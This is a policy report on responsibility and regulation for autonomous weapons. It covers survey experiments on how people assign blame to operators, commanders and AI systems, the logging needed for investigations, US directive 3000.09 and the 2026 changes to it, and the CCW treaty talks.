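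The operator is most exposed to blame in the supervised partner arrangement under veto. The operator's job includes preventing wrongful attacks, and the screen has a button for that. When the log shows that the operator did not press it, this looks to an outsider like a plain failure. But the operator in the lorry case had thirty seconds, a second alert and no access to the liaison officer's message.

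A reviewer who approves attacks is also exposed to blame, especially when requests arrive quickly, although the attack cannot go ahead until the reviewer approves it. A pilot with a loyal wingman chooses the target and has more real control, so more of any blame the pilot receives is deserved. Under full delegation, no operator is close to the attack, and blame is more likely to fall on the commander or the machine.

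Military practice fits Elish's idea only in part. According to Hawley, an Army board wanted to reprimand an officer over the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, but the Army punished nobody for the first. Blaming a crew invites questions about its training, so an army may prefer to call the event an accident. The operators then escape punishment, and the victims' families have no one to hold responsible.

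### How people assign blame

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested where people put blame when a machine is involved. They turned Sparrow's example into a short story in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. In half the versions, the pilot was an experienced human, and in the rest it was an AI system that could make its own decisions. After exclusions, 307 people in three countries rated how responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

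People judged the bombing equally wrong in both versions but divided the responsibility differently. The table shows the size of each change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Country | Participants | Fall in the pilot's responsibility when the pilot was AI | Rise in the general's responsibility |
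|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

When the pilot was an AI, people held the general more responsible and the pilot less, and the average for the two together did not change significantly. They still held the general less responsible for the AI pilot's crime than they held a human pilot for the same act. They also blamed the machine itself, an idea Sparrow had expected people to baulk at. Its average rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan.

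The story describes a deliberate crime, so it tests Sparrow's case better than it tests a mistake like the lorry. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, which varied a drone's autonomy and asked about errors that killed civilians. The more autonomous the drone, the less respondents blamed its operator.

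Operators seem to lose much of this benefit when they have a chance to intervene. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for a machine's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control. This held even when the person had no time to do so, as in a self-driving car crash. A veto button gives a weapon's operator the same kind of theoretical control. Participants also preferred machines with a manual mode, even when they were more expensive or less efficient, so the public may demand a veto button and then blame an operator who had no time to use it.

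*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) compared the arrangements directly, but in a hospital scenario where an AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. In the first experiment, 260 participants rated the nurse about equally responsible whether the nurse had to authorise the decision or could only step in to change it. Both ratings differed greatly, by more than 1.39 standard deviations, from the rating for a nurse who had no role once the system was running. If people judge soldiers the same way, an operator who can only veto an attack will get about as much blame as one who must authorise it, despite having much less control.

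The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it didn't, participants put more blame on the technical staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. These effects were statistically significant but small, explaining about 2% and 3% of the variation in the ratings. The nurse's rating did not change significantly. Participants recognised that the designers had failed but did not blame the nurse less for having to work with a bad system, which is close to what Elish describes.

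Research on driving suggests the same. TU Delft's AiTech paper on meaningful human control, published in *AI and Ethics*, describes an experiment in which people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car for a crash, although they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid it.

Other results suggest that people treat blame as a fixed amount to be split between humans and machines. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the third, more blame for one party meant less for the other, whether that party was a person or a machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a person gave an AI system a harmless goal and the system used illegal means to reach it. Participants blamed the AI more than the person.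 The same reaction could shift blame away from a commander who sets lawful limits for a drone, or from a ministry that describes its drone as an independent agent after a disaster.

Some evidence suggests that superiors do escape punishment this way. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) measured punishment instead of asking for ratings, and found that people who delegated a task to a machine were punished less than people who delegated to a human. That fits badly with the extra responsibility that Kneer and Christen's participants assigned to the general. People may say that a commander is more responsible and still be reluctant to punish the commander, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

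Blame for not attacking may matter just as much as blame for attacking. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study of a drone strike that could stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. A reviewer who expects more blame for cancelling has a reason to click "accept" when in doubt.

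Developers' share of the blame can differ from their share of the payment. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more, whereas American law on combat tends to have the opposite result.

Most of these participants read short stories and had nothing at stake in their answers. Officers on a court martial hear evidence for days and know what working at such a console is like, so they may be more forgiving of operators. The experiments are better evidence of how the public and the press would react in the first week after an attack.

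### What the records would have to show

For ordinary weapons, an investigator can usually trace a failure to one of three causes, which *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* lists as human error in use, human error earlier in design or procurement, and physical damage. The lorry case doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The drone was undamaged, the software did what its makers had trained it to do, and the people using it followed their procedures.

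| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did the software label the lorry a launcher? | The original sensor data, the software version and the confidence threshold |
| What did the pilot, reviewer or operator see, and for how long? | A recording of the screen, including other alerts open at the time |
| What could they have found out? | The times at which messages reached headquarters, and who could open them |
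| Who accepted the risk of a false label? | The test results, signed by the officer who approved the mission |
| Could anyone still have stopped the attack? | A log of the data link, including messages that did not get through |

Most systems could record the first and last of these automatically. The second is the most important for judging the operator fairly, and the easiest to leave out. A log that records only whether the operator clicked will make a moral crumple zone worse, because it preserves the operator's failure but not the twenty-one requests before it. The fourth would do the most to close the gap in responsibility at the top, because an officer who has signed a page stating that the software mislabels 2% of lorries can't later claim that nobody could have known.

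Full delegation makes evidence easier to lose. A drone that destroys itself on impact also destroys its sensor data, and jamming can stop it from sending a copy first. Drones that work in groups could store one another's final pictures, so that the pictures are kept if any of the group returns. Otherwise an investigator may depend on luck, as in Zaporizhzhia, where the makers of the Russian drone had not encrypted its computer.

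Someone also has to be willing to open the records, which the army that carried out the attack normally holds and can classify. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) lists political resistance to accountability, along with automation bias and opaque systems, among the reasons human oversight of AI targeting fails in practice. The American inquiry into the Minab strike was still unpublished eight months later. The Senate's draft defence bill includes record-keeping duties, but a complete log helps victims' families only if a court, a parliament or an independent inspector can demand to see it.

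## What the rules allow under each model

American policy allows all three models, including full delegation, although the Congressional Research Service notes that news reports have often claimed otherwise. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. It sets conditions for designing, testing and using them, and requires senior officials to approve some of them in advance.

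### What the American directive requires

Every weapon the directive covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording is deliberately loose. The US government explained in a 2018 paper that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. This judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a commander can exercise it before launch, and nobody has to steer the weapon or approve each shot.

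The drawback is that the directive sets no minimum level of judgement. A commander who spends an hour on the test results and a map of the target area exercises more judgement than one who signs the same order in ten seconds, but the directive offers no way to tell whether either has done enough. It also requires that operators be trained in a weapon's limitations and have controls that a trained person can readily understand. These more practical requirements are probably more useful. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, for example, had been given little training on false alarms.

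Some weapons also need a *senior review* before formal development starts and again before they enter service. At the first review, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research must all approve the weapon. At the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and all three must approve it again.

The directive does not apply at all to unarmed vehicles, mines or cyber tools. Among the weapons it does cover, these need no senior review:

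- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode for choosing their own targets
- weapons under an operator's supervision that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- weapons under an operator's supervision that protect uncrewed vehicles on operations
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

The supervised weapons qualify only if they target objects, not people. The table applies these rules to the three models.

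| Weapon | American category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed loyal wingman | Outside the directive | No |
| Armed wingman that can attack only targets a person selects | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Armed wingman with a mode for finding its own targets | Autonomous in that mode | Yes, even if pilots rarely use the mode |
| Missile defence of a crewed base, under an operator's veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
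| Swarm that can attack only a tank formation a person has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Swarm that hunts for any tank of one model in a valley | Autonomous | Yes |

A wingman's category depends on what its designers built into it. The uncrewed jet in the earlier example defended itself subject to a veto and later hunted for warships. An exemption covers the self-defence but not the hunt, so an air force that wanted both would have to put the jet through the review.

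The exemption for missile defence is harder to justify. It exists because incoming missiles leave very little time, and the weapon usually protects a small area its crew knows well. But both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved this kind of system, and an aircraft counts as an object even with a crew inside. The exemption removes only the senior review, so the weapon must still pass ordinary testing. But three senior officials need not ask how often it mistakes aircraft for missiles, an error that can kill friendly aircrew.

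A swarm that chooses its own targets gets the closest scrutiny, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". That need is most likely in wartime, when engineers change drone software quickly and have the least time to test it. Congress requires the department to notify lawmakers of any waiver and to report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

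Even when no exemption or waiver applies, the review assesses a type of weapon rather than a particular mission. Software that mistakes 2% of timber lorries for launchers might be acceptable in a desert but disastrous in a valley with 200 lorries, and only the commander who sends the drones can know which case applies.

### The changes of 2026

According to Arms Control Today, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy for buying AI on 9 January 2026 that would require companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. No American law or policy bans autonomous weapons as such, so lawful use includes them.

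The order did not formally drop the requirement for human judgement, although some critics concluded that it had. The requirement is in the directive, which the Congressional Research Service still described as current policy in late March. The president ordered the directive rewritten in June, which he would have had no reason to do if it had lapsed. The critics' worry about what happens in practice is more reasonable, because the order implied that the department would reconsider earlier restraints, and Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force.

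The new terms soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using. The Pentagon wanted to change the contract to remove safeguards against using Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. Anthropic refused, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today called "unprecedented coercive actions" against it.

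Anthropic's terms on autonomous weapons were stricter than the government's own policy, so the dispute was partly about who should set the limits. One argument for the Pentagon is that elected governments should decide how their armed forces fight, and that commanders can't make plans that depend on software whose maker may forbid a mission. One argument for Anthropic is that the maker may know better than the buyer where a model is unreliable, and that a general promise of lawful use doesn't keep an unreliable model out of a weapon. In either case, a contract is a weak safeguard because it binds only one company, and the Pentagon can buy from another.

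On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy. By law, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it, so Congress could learn of a revision before the public does.

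Opinions differed on how risky a rewrite would be. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of targeting decisions makes it easier to kill and so to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon and co-wrote the experiment on identifying aircraft, was less worried because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the role of human judgement into law. Just Security favoured updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

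A Pentagon official added to the confusion by telling NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, because the directive defines and permits weapons that attack with no operator in the loop. The official may have meant only that a person decides to launch the weapon, but that is true of nearly every weapon, whether or not anyone supervises it after launch.

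### The defence bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would write the human-judgement requirement and the review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer remove them by issuing a new directive. Arms Control Today reports that it also adds specific requirements to the vague word "appropriate". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and would have to send its controllers adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place, and could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

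Most loyal wingmen and supervised partners could meet these conditions, at least while the link works. Full delegation would have much more difficulty, because no operator can supervise or take manual control of a drone that keeps hunting for targets after it loses its link. A strict reading of the draft would therefore forbid what makes delegation useful against jamming. The draft could also be read more loosely, as requiring only that the controls exist, even if no signal can reach them. The committee otherwise wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, which makes the looser reading more likely.

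The draft also depends on people to enforce it. It would make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for checking that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two thirds.

The House committee's shorter version required the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, but left most of the detail to the department. On 8 December the Senate committee released a text negotiators had agreed on, but it was not yet law. The Senate's rules on autonomous weapons will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version the president signs. In the summer, Arms Control Today had called their prospects uncertain.

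### Britain, China, Russia and Austria

Other governments set out their positions mainly in Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers.

British policy, published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. That involvement can mean watching the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so Britain accepts full delegation in principle. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, Britain's delegate argues that human control is only one of the controls a weapon may need. On this view, a boundary programmed into a drone also counts as control, provided a person judged where to put it.

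China has proposed a very narrow ban on autonomous weapons. Its 2022 working paper describes unacceptable weapons by five features: they are lethal, work without human control for the whole task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing. A drone with a recall signal would then be allowed, even if jamming usually blocked the signal.

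Russia opposes new restrictions. Its delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that he had found no convincing argument for them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. He described human control as important but wanted each state to choose its form. Russia could then decide that a person who picks a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target has sufficient control over the drone sent to attack it.

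Austria, a member of the European Union, wants a binding treaty under which people always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Its delegate warned at the same meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine existing law. The other three policies differ enough to support this warning. A drone that hunts for launchers inside a preset area could meet Britain's requirements and fall outside China's ban, while Russia's policy would leave its owner to decide whether people controlled it.

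### The UN draft and its two tiers

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A group of government experts, chaired since 2024 by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, spent 30 days in formal meetings on the elements of a possible agreement. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), has the two-tier structure that most supporters of a treaty want, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

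The first tier prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with the laws of war. It also prohibits using a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as those laws require. These bans mostly restate existing law, a weakness that Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) criticised. They would still rule out releasing a drone into a town without limiting where or how long it operates, because nobody could predict whom it would hit.

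The second tier contains more new provisions. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement, and build in a way for it to be deactivated or to disable itself. A drone with no radio could meet the last condition with a timer, so the draft does not require a person to be able to recall it. The word "should" makes all these measures weaker than the prohibitions.

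The experts then argued over which weapons the agreement would cover. In a formal session in September, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that the test is what a weapon can do, not what its makers designed it to do. A weapon that attacks only a particular formation that people have identified is different from one that picks its own targets from a class. This distinction resembles the American one and leaves the same doubt about a tank formation that scatters. The capability test could also bring a Patriot battery or an armed wingman under the agreement because of a mode that its crew has switched off.

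Another argument concerned the chair's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer clearly applied to control. Israel supported the change because the old phrase might suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout an attack. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), wanted "human" attached to both "control" and "judgment".

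Singapore was right that constant control is impossible in a case like the ship that will be hit in forty seconds. But that doesn't justify dropping human control elsewhere. A drone that spends forty minutes over a valley leaves time for someone to intervene if there is a link. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offered a better solution at the same session. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but doesn't necessarily require them to control the weapon directly. A ship's captain can control the effects by switching on an automatic defence only when no friendly aircraft are near.

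The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described this as agreement by all 128 states on the basic elements. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", and Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Turkey accepted the text only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. The consensus shows that states can agree on a vocabulary, which is useful, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would accept as law.

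### The Red Cross position

In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and asked states to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military "by nature". A missile launcher is military by nature because it has no civilian use. A farm lorry becomes a lawful target only through its use, for example while it carries ammunition, and a bridge may become one because of its location.

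The distinction suits machines well because software can recognise a launcher by its shape, but can't tell from a lorry's shape what it is carrying. The rule would allow a Harpy to attack a military air defence radar, but would stop an army from sending a drone down a road to attack whatever ordinary lorries it finds. It would not prevent errors, because the software could still mistake a lorry for a launcher and attack it. The ICRC therefore still wants its earlier limits on time, area and scale, and told the September session that states must not treat these as optional.

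This would restrict armies considerably. Ukraine's longer-range drones have done much of their damage to supply lorries, and a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed might not count as military by nature. Infantry are also among the most common targets in that war. An army could still attack both, but a person would have to select each target, which requires a communications link that can be jammed.

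### The review conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the CCW's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, to open negotiations on a binding agreement. The UN General Assembly had already called for the experts to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiation", and Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

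The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. It instead gave the experts a mandate to "elaborate" an agreement in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the agreement is drafted whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary standards, while Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

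The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Both reactions are reasonable. Drafting an agreement goes further than the experts' earlier task of formulating elements, but a state that opposes binding rules gave up nothing in November because it can still block them in 2028.

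### How each proposal would treat the three models

The table compares the American rules with the main proposals. A wingman whose pilot selects each target belongs in the first column, with approval systems. A wingman that the pilot allows to choose targets belongs in one of the other two columns.

| Rule or proposal | A person selects each target | The machine fires unless a person vetoes | Full delegation |
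|---|---|---|---|
| US directive of 2023 | Allowed | Allowed, with no senior review for local defence against objects | Allowed after senior review or a waiver |
| Senate committee's draft | Allowed | Allowed, with records and a working means of intervention | Doubtful once the link is lost |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Not covered, unless the weapon could also choose targets itself | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits and with a way to disable the weapon |
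| ICRC | Not the main concern | Only against objects that are military by nature | The same, with strict limits on time, area and scale |
| Human Rights Watch | Not the main concern | Depends on whether the veto gives meaningful control, with a ban on targeting people | A ban on targeting people and on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control |

All of these rules are least strict when a person selects each target, and none sets a minimum time for doing so. The intelligence failure at Minab would not have broken any of the proposed limits on autonomous weapons, because people chose the school from a target file. The UN draft's request that states reduce automation bias covers only weapons that can choose their own targets. A treaty could therefore fail to regulate the kind of AI support used in the largest campaigns so far.

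### The case for and against a treaty

Supporters of new limits argue that the laws of war were not written for machines that select targets, and that vague duties need concrete limits. An attacker must already take feasible precautions, but nobody knows whether this allows a drone to hunt for forty minutes or nine hours. Agreed limits would help commanders who want to act lawfully and courts that have to judge them. Supporters also want the limits agreed soon, because drones that choose targets are spreading and armies find it easier to give up a weapon before they have built their plans around it.

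Opponents reply that existing law already covers every weapon and that autonomy may protect civilians. In a March 2018 paper, the United States argued that automated identification and tracking could let weapons hit military targets more accurately. That is possible, especially for software that breaks off an attack when a civilian appears, but most two-tier proposals would allow such software. The argument is therefore stronger against a total ban than against rules on where, when and against which targets an army may use autonomous weapons.

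Verification is a more serious difficulty, because an inspector can count missiles but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software requires a person's consent to attack. An army can also change that software overnight. Rules about physical design and target type would be somewhat easier to check. Investigators learned the design and target types of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but only after it had killed three people, and encryption would have hidden the target types.

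The other serious objection is that the states most likely to use these weapons may refuse to join. Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW so that no single state has a veto, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but it still led most countries to give up a weapon that many of them had used. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave it because they expected to need mines against an army that had never accepted the ban. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would be in the same position if their neighbours stayed out, and jamming would make the disadvantage worse.
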